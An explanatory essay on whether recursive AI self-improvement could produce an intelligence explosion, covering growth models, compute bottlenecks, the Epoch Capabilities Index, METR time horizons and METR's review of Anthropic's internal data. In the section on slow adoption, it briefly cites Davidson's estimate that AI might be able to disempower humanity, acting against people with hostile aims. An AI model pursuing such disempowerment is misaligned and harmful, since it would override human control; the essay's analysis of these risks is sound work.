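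Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, meets both conditions. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity can occur even if speed does not double with each generation, for example if the tenth generation is a hundred times as fast as the first and the hundredth is ten thousand times as fast. There is no singularity if the tenth is only ten times as fast as the first and the hundredth only a hundred times.

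If no generation can take less than three months, Solomonoff's first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later one also takes 3 months. After four years, when the original series reaches infinity, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are 512 times as fast. With a six-month minimum, they are 16 times as fast after four years and 64 times as fast after five. Either minimum replaces the infinity with exponential growth, but the sixteenfold yearly increase under the three-month minimum would still be an abrupt takeoff by most definitions.

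Ord thinks there is very likely some minimum time that each round of improvement takes. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades, and developing better training methods takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but this affects only a small part of what makes AI better, so this loop should soon run out of useful changes.

According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), when a language model criticises and revises its own answers, the gains level off after a few rounds. Systems that rewrite their own code still depend on tests that people designed. Zhang and colleagues relate these limits to von Neumann's idea that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while above it the process "can become explosive". They suggest that an AI system would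 cross a similar threshold if it could simulate its own workings and decide what to change. This is a hypothesis, and long research projects that train new models may not have the same limits as a model correcting itself.

In Ord's picture, an explosion begins with exponential growth at the pace of human research. Growth then accelerates while AI shortens each generation. Once generations cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and it finally levels off near some limit. Ord warns that self-improvement would still not be safe, since even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous.

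### Gains that reproduce

Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same feedback with a "reproduction number", which corresponds to the growth factor in Yudkowsky's nuclear chain reaction. This number is the boost that better AI gives to research, multiplied by the share of that boost that survives testing and training, and divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

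In the simplest version of the model, spending more money or hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing this number. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that gains are reproducing, and the number could pass 1 before anyone noticed progress accelerating. The length of a cycle again limits the speed. If the number is 2 and each cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can at most double every six months, no matter how much research a company does in that time.

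The number can also fall back below 1 as easy discoveries run out. Progress made before it falls is not lost, so a short burst can have lasting effects. Burtsev compared several scenarios with a baseline in which human-level AI arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. Feedback that never reached the threshold still brought superintelligence forward by 22 years. Very strong feedback produced human-level AI after four and a half years and superintelligence less than six months later. These dates are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate different patterns, not to fit data.

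The model is also a reason to look beyond individual companies. If two laboratories' own gains each reproduce at a rate of only 0.7, but each laboratory also gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the rate for the pair is 1.1. Progress could then sustain itself across the industry even though neither laboratory could sustain it alone. Such an explosion would fit Hanson's view that improvements spread between competitors, but it could still be fast.

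### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to work out whether the acceleration of AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning it needs no growth in labour, compute or other outside inputs. In a note for METR (2026), two of them said they wanted to know whether to expect the rapid progress of the past five years to accelerate.

One proposed condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three quantities is above 1. The first, the return to research (λ/β), is estimated at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year.

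The second is how much AI's capability rises when algorithms improve. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. On their scale, the value is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The third is how much research effort increases with each extra point of capability. There is almost no evidence on this, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out what it would have to be for the condition to hold. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each ECI point would have to make research roughly 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model raised Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

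They then estimated the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. This is below 15%, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

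The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs:

- Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.
- The average hides the trend. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19%, above the threshold.
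- If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%. If they improve 2.5-fold, it rises to 18%.

The calculation is useful mainly because it turns a vague argument into a question that companies could answer. It is weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold, and even weaker evidence that it will stay there. Total research output also rises by less than the reported gains in coding productivity, because experiments need computing power as well as people.

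Naam was more sceptical in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), calculating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, compared with about 1.7 times by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Much of the difference could come from the choice of productivity figure. If the METR survey's range replaces Anthropic's fourfold gain, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's estimate. Naam calls for better data and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

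Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also think an explosion is unlikely. They found that AI progress has accelerated, but that each further unit of progress takes more research spending. They estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This supports a positive β, which most people who expect an explosion also accept. By itself it does not show that β is greater than λ, or that the extra work AI can do won't make up for the difficulty.

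Naam also argues that automating all of AI research would not remove diminishing returns, and Jones's model implies the same. Full automation may still be necessary for AI research to keep accelerating itself. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains a result by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their model, automating invention leads to rapidly accelerating growth only if machines can do all of it. If some important part still needs people, growth stays steady. A company could therefore automate most of its research and speed it up greatly without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining.

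### Spurts and wider loops

Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid for a while and then stalls, because AI may be much better at improving some parts of an AI system than others. If AI makes one of two equally costly steps almost free but cannot improve the other, the total cost falls only by about half. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, using the chip more fully can at most double the program's speed.

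A loop could also speed up AI research, mathematics and programming without speeding up much else. Hanson, in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (November 2026), considers this a central disagreement with those who expect an explosion. He doubts that accelerating gains in mathematics and coding would soon transform society. Good mathematicians tend to be good at learning other difficult things, he argues, but a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics would not get rich. Cunningham and colleagues agree that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but note that it might produce a method that lets AI learn other tasks quickly.

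Revenue could also strengthen the loop, because better AI earns more money to spend on the chips and data that improve AI further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson et al., 2026) shows that this economic feedback and the feedback between fields of research can together produce explosive growth, even if neither is strong enough to do so alone. Forethought distinguishes intelligence explosions that need only better software from those that also need better chip designs or more chip factories. It considers an acceleration very likely eventually if AI automates everything from software to chip production. Loops that involve factories take longer, so they are better evidence for eventual rapid growth than for a takeoff within months.

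### What data would settle it

The most valuable measurement would be of the missing third quantity in Cunningham and colleagues' condition, which is how much extra capability adds to productivity. They suggest measuring it with a randomised trial. For instance, a company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, and compare their progress. A gain well above 15% per ECI point would suggest that the loop was already self-sustaining, and a gain of 2% would suggest that it was far from self-sustaining. A cheaper method would be to survey managers on how much faster they think their teams would go with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

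AI companies could also publish how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. No public figures exist for the last category. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, but this increase is hard to interpret without the starting share. Better estimates of algorithmic progress since 2024, and of the share of technical advances that AI produces, would narrow the range further.

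Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If these times kept falling, from months to weeks, an important obstacle to an explosion would be weakening. If they stopped falling, growth could still be rapid but could not become singular.

Some popular signs of an explosion are less informative. A quantity that grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be growing faster than exponentially, but it would never become infinite if that pattern continued. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. It could in theory become infinite once a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task METR tests, even if the system was still poor at learning or at inventing new ideas.

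Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, even good data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because the returns to research could rise or fall later. For example, METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but this doesn't show whether it will double again. Burtsev therefore recommends tracking, over several cycles of development, whether each gain in AI's research ability is more or less effective than the previous one at producing the next.

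## Whether compute, experiments and the physical world set the pace

Research involves thinking as well as waiting for a training run to finish, a factory to deliver chips or a drug trial to report results. The simplest growth equations ignore this difference and treat research as a single activity that speeds up whenever AI researchers are added. An input that nobody can speed up or replace is a bottleneck, and it can turn a hard takeoff into a soft one.

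Suppose AI makes 80% of research work 100 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. In a project that used to take 100 days, 80 days of work would shrink to 0.8 days and the other 20 days would stay the same. The project would take 20.8 days, which is only about 4.8 times faster. Speeding up the AI further would hardly help, because the project would still take 20 days even if the AI did its part instantly.

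If getting from human-level AI to vastly superior AI takes ten years of research at the human pace, doing all of that research a hundred times faster would cut the time to about five weeks. If 20% of the work still went at the human pace, research would go only 4.8 times faster overall and take 25 months. If 5% did, it would go about 17 times faster and take seven months. The time needed therefore depends more on how much of the work stays slow than on how fast the AI thinks.

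The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) applies this reasoning to fields from cancer drugs to software design. In his model, the gain depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The calculation above assumes that researchers must still do all the slow work. If AI let them plan the project so well that they needed only half of that work, the project would take 10.8 days and go about nine times faster.

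### The elasticity of substitution

The main inputs to AI research are research labour (human or artificial) and compute for experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one can replace the other. It is roughly the percentage by which a company minimising its costs would raise its compute per researcher if wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute.

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute. When it is below 1, they are complements. At zero, a company needs them in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs a driver for every taxi on the road.

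Many economic models use this formula for research effort:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is compute, L is labour, σ is the elasticity and γ is the weight of compute. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling that depends only on compute. The table shows how many times faster research goes when compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

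| Elasticity | 1,000 times the labour | 1,000,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 266 | About 250,000 | None |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. One estimate for American manufacturing, 0.7, gives a ceiling of about six. Researchers at Epoch AI cited this estimate to argue that a software-only explosion would soon fizzle out.

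### Two answers from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used for research. They then examined how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to labour.

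In the baseline version, the input is the amount of compute. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that labour's share of the budget shrank. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that a large number of AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

The other version counts experiments close in size to the company's largest model, because a laboratory training a model 100 times bigger may need experiments 100 times bigger to learn anything useful about it. Such experiments became more expensive as chips became cheaper, because their size grew faster than chip prices fell. Their price also rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable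 from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas were getting easier to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In one version, companies bought more compute because it had become cheap, while in the other they made the same purchases because they could not do without large experiments and so paid more for them.

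The data are too weak to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that each company could always run the same number of full-size experiments, so the data cannot show what happens when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest went to experiments.

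The baseline estimate is also fragile. It falls to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, when compute prices are calculated with a different method. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Compute would still be important even if the elasticity were exactly 1, which removes the ceiling. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, a thousand times as much labour would make research only ten times faster. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a weight of that size cuts the effective returns to research to about a third, too low for software progress to keep accelerating by itself.

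### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

Forethought doubts that figures from factories are a good guide to AI research. They usually come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour by thousands or millions. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer ones. When Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland asked eight AI researchers what would happen if all their colleagues were as good as the best, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster.

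Better researchers could also get more out of the same chips. They could stop unpromising experiments early, choose ideas more carefully, or test them on small models and extrapolate the results. Each improvement in efficiency would let them run more experiments at a given level of ability.

Small experiments may not be enough if some methods work only in large models. But Forethought points out that over the past decade training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest models. Algorithms kept improving anyway. This is a strong reply to the pessimistic version of Whitfill and Wu's model. It does not show that progress would continue with a fixed stock of chips, because the total compute for experiments rose throughout that decade.

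There is also some evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would bring no benefit until a company had enough compute to use it. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models simply because companies were building them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suited the chips they had.

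Forethought's best guess for AI research is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, and it concludes that compute would probably not hold back the early stages of an explosion. That is slightly too optimistic, since with a thousand times the labour, research would be only a third as fast at an elasticity of 0.83 as at 1, though still ten times faster than now. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

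### Chips, power and capital

If compute limits the pace of progress, that limit rises as companies get more chips. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, a limit of 32 times today's pace would rise to about 350 times in two years. Progress could therefore still be very fast, but it would follow the growth of the chip supply instead of accelerating by itself.

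The supply may not keep growing at this rate. Chips need data centres, which need land, cooling and a lot of electricity. In the United States, local opposition ended at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have been cancelled over three years. That sum is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars the industry spends each year, but Cunningham and colleagues expect political barriers to matter more as AI becomes more powerful.

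Capital may be a tighter limit. AI companies' revenues have roughly tripled each year, but most of their spending still comes from outside investors. If spending on AI hardware started at $500 billion a year and grew 2.5-fold annually, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would exceed the world's annual output of about $100 trillion within six years. Well before then, either spending would have to grow more slowly or AI would have to make the economy grow much faster.

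### Davidson's compute-centric model

A forecast of takeoff has to combine these limits with the extra research that AI can do. The best-known model that does this is in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. It produced the three-year forecast for going from automating 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to automating all of them. A task counts once AI could "readily" automate it, meaning that organisations would find this profitable and could adapt their work within a year.

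The model measures progress by the effective compute that goes into the largest training run, which rises with better software, cheaper computing and higher spending. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute for its training as AI able to do 20% of them. He arrived at his forecast in stages:

- With human investment alone, effective compute grows about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years to cross.
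- Extra bottlenecks and complications in the full model lengthen this to 12 years.
- Partly automated research and the extra investment that AI attracts shorten it to about five years.
- The median falls to about three years when Davidson repeats the calculation with many possible values for each input. Some of these make the gap smaller or make AI research easier to automate than other work.

The size of the gap matters most. Davidson thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible. At the first stage's pace, crossing the smallest gap would take two years and the largest 16. He based the range on weak evidence from biology and AI benchmarks, so the model's results can't be more certain than that guess.

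Takeoffs of less than a year mostly result from a small gap combined with a sudden rise in spending. If the largest training run uses only a small fraction of the world's AI chips, a company can quickly make it much bigger by buying or renting more chips. A takeoff that begins when one training run already uses a large share of the chips would probably be slower, because fewer would be left to add.

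The model leaves out data, delays in training and using new systems, and sudden breakthroughs. Delays would lengthen the takeoff, while breakthroughs could shorten it. Davidson therefore widened his own estimate to between 0.3 and 20 years, with a 10% chance of a shorter takeoff and a 10% chance of a longer one. He also expected superintelligence to follow within a year of AI that could do all cognitive tasks, because an enormous amount of AI labour would then be available for research.

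*GATE* (2025), an online simulator that Epoch AI hosts, models how investment pays for effective compute, how that compute automates tasks, and how automation affects output and further investment. Users choose the assumptions, so the results are scenarios, not a single forecast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* focuses on what happens after AI has taken over AI research. Its results depend especially on how much automation initially speeds up research and how far software can improve before reaching its effective limits.

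### From software to factories

Davidson's model combines the software loop, which could complete a cycle in weeks or months, with slower ones. A loop through chip design takes longer because a manufacturer has to produce and test each new design. A loop through chip production takes longer still because it requires building factories and their machines. In the widest loop, AI makes the whole economy richer, and that wealth pays for more chips, data and research.

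Only the software loop could plausibly cause a takeoff within weeks or months, but it is also the loop most vulnerable to a fixed supply of compute. If the software loop is too weak, the takeoff has to wait for the physical loops, as in the slow view that Cotra describes in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (Planned Obsolescence).

Feedback loops that run through physical production are slower but could still be powerful. Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. Automating research alone might not have that effect. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* presents a simple simulation that reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI takes over further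 tasks quickly enough, but that condition assumes much of what sceptics dispute.

The economic loop can also run inside a single company, through its revenue, well before AI changes national output. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Hanson argues that even a strong software loop might do little for other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms and are all the software loop needs, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output.

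If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency made AI 8% better at AI research, but successive doublings improved its ability to run a hospital by 8%, then 4%, then 2%, AI research could accelerate while hospital management hardly changed. This gap could arise because a computer can test a program in seconds, but it takes longer to find out whether a hospital's new policy has worked.

Forethought replies that better software, by definition, needs less data as well as less compute to reach the same ability. An explosion inside a data centre should therefore produce methods that learn from very few examples, and these methods would probably work outside it too. This is a good answer to a shortage of examples, but AI systems would still have to wait for results. If a policy takes five years to show its effects, even a system that could learn everything from one example would have to wait that long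 to see them.

### Tasks that resist automation

Even broadly capable AI would not transform the economy at once if some essential tasks were hard to automate. Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose model of automated invention appeared earlier, relate this to an effect the economist William Baumol described. When machines make something cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on what machines have not improved. Farming, for example, became much more productive and is now a small part of rich economies. Growth comes to depend on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

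The same arithmetic applies to the economy as to the research project. If AI did half of all work at no cost and the other half stayed as slow as before, output would double. If that doubling took ten years, the economy would grow by about 7% a year, which would be extraordinary for a rich country but far from a singularity.

This argument once made Davidson more sceptical of rapid growth, but he gives it less weight in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. He expects AI that could do 90% of cognitive tasks to master the other 10% fairly soon, because it would greatly speed up AI research and attract much more investment. This is convincing for tasks that AI cannot do because it is not yet capable enough, but less convincing for work that needs a body, that the law reserves for people, or that customers want a person to do.

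### More code, little extra output

So far, AI has increased activity more than results. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the average Anthropic engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, about twice the productivity gain that the company's staff reported. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because a longer program is not necessarily better, and someone still has to decide what to build and check that it works.

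The gap is much wider in the rest of the economy. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026), nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three years. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adopt technology slowly, but the survey may miss some benefits. In a separate study, people said how much money they would need to give up AI chatbots, and their answers suggested that users gain considerably more than AI companies earn.

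AI could advance quickly for several years while the economy changes slowly. Davidson's three-year forecast is about what AI could do. He expected organisations to take about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of economic tasks to using it for more than 95%, though he thought AI companies would use it in their own research almost as soon as it was ready. He gave a 15% chance that AI would be able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year, about 3% of world output, to the economy. Slow adoption by firms would not protect anyone from such a system if it had hostile aims, because it would act without their approval.

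How far AI could get ahead of its adoption depends on how much compute its progress needs. If software can keep improving on the chips that companies already own, a laboratory needs few customers to continue. If progress needs ever more chips, the laboratory has to buy them and investors will eventually want revenue from the rest of the economy, so slow adoption would slow AI development.

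## What measurements of AI progress show so far

Evidence that AI progress has accelerated is not enough to show that AI is the cause, because people could have devised a better training method without AI's help. AI could also do a large share of the research while progress stays on its old trend, because the remaining problems have become harder. Neither acceleration nor a large AI share of research would show a sudden jump in ability, since a trend can steepen without a break.

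### How the yardsticks work

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that took different tests on one scale. Each model has an unknown ability and each test an unknown difficulty, and a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a mathematics index built on this principle. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

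1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. A model one unit above the difficulty is right 73% of the time, one three units above 95%, and one five units above 99%. The index therefore needs a steady supply of harder tests to tell the strongest models apart.

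The size of a point on Epoch AI's mathematics index is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, to make the index comparable with the ECI. Nobody has shown that going from 140 to 150 takes as much research, or matters as much to the world, as going from 150 to 160. Anyone who says that progress has doubled on such an index assumes those steps are equal.

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that no single benchmark was easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for the models of 2025, so METR combined three. One has 66 small software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. METR timed people on the tasks, and it estimates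 how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures fit a curve on which each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The same curve implies that the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven seconds, though it may be wrong so far from the two points. A company that wants an AI to do research unsupervised needs a success rate much closer to 99% than to 50%.

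METR also has too few long tasks. It attributed the upper end of its range for Opus 4.5, more than 20 hours, to limited test data. In January 2026 it added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March it corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. By May it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

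Long tasks also differ in ways that a single number doesn't capture. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* notes that AI does best when it can build something in small steps and test each one. It has more trouble when the work depends on a clever idea or on understanding a complicated whole, as with programs that run on many machines at once. Passing a test is also a lower standard than being useful. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

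### The public trend

Both measures show faster progress since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons used to grow about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, and that METR's revised figures imply growth of about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. It predicted that the faster pace would be temporary. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, had started from a small share of computing budgets, and companies could not keep expanding it so quickly once it took a large share.

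In April 2026 Epoch AI tested for acceleration more formally by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, its own mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The first curve was a straight line. The second used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for older models. The third was a line that could bend, the next four steepened gradually, and the last was a hyperbola.

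A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data only, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, a single straight line predicted poorly and the two separate lines predicted best. Those two lines show a one-off rise when reasoning models appeared, and progress about two to three times as fast among reasoning models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, the single line predicted best.

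Epoch AI thinks WeirdML V2 may differ because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not been training for. The data before reasoning models also cover only about a year, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. For each, several steepening curves fit the data almost as well as the two lines. The study is therefore good evidence that progress accelerated in those fields, but it cannot distinguish a single change of pace from the start of a hyperbola.

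Reasoning models probably caused that acceleration. Human researchers developed them in 2024, when AI could do little research of its own, which is evidence against interpreting the acceleration as recursive self-improvement.

Public scores have risen fairly steadily since then. Epoch AI gives 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. It estimates a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Even if AI had begun to speed up its own development a great deal, the public scores would barely have shown it.

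Growth in an industry's total can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold throughout. The combined rate rose largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total.

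### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Outsiders normally see only the models that companies release. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research, and they published their conclusions on 5 November. According to their account, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, they saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of computing power and the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

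The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The calculation includes three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but had not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that these models explain why the figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with Haiku 5.5.

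Overall, METR estimates the pace of AI progress in October 2026 at twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks and combines the scores with evidence that is not public.

They were confident that training compute was not the reason, because it had not started growing faster. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI risk, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, which is METR's best guess, then without AI Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

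The 80% figure is much less certain than the doubling. It is based partly on progress having sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours, but METR thought other causes had probably also played a large role in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI had changed how they worked, and one described finding promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but Anthropic had no comparable group working without AI.

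METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This is relevant to the dispute over whether limited computing power would stop an intelligence explosion, because earlier estimates used rough figures from outside the companies. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final assessment. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind that assessment from the public version.

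### Redactions, doubts and replies

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions and say which ones depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to fit the evidence together, so publishing everything might not have settled the argument.

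Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was hard to say exactly by how much. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable concern about methods for speeding up research, but Anthropic was deciding what the public could learn about its own work, and it is less clear that the concern applies to every summary statistic.

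METR listed reasons why its own estimate could be wrong in either direction. A German reprint of its summary, uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes both sets:

- The estimate may be too high if causes other than AI mattered more than METR thought, if the AECI relies too heavily on tasks that a computer can check, or if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.
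- It may be too low if some growth rates have recently risen further, if AI takes over more of the research, or if the AECI understates what the models can do in the real world.

The most important of these is the possibility that Anthropic started from a slow pace, because a company catching up with its rivals can double its pace without moving the frontier any faster. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when analysts compare its models with those of other companies. METR said this might be because Anthropic was catching up, or because its models were less tuned to the tests. Either could help explain why Anthropic's pace doubled while the public trend stayed steady, and so could the gap between released and unreleased models.

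Toby Ord made the strongest criticism of the test scores. Mythos came out of a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. As an invented example, suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year and then gains 27, of which 7 came from one unusually large run. Its total gain is 1.9 times the old rate, but without those 7 points its underlying pace is only 1.4 times the old one. Ord also got 1.4 from Anthropic's actual scores after allowing for the size of Mythos.

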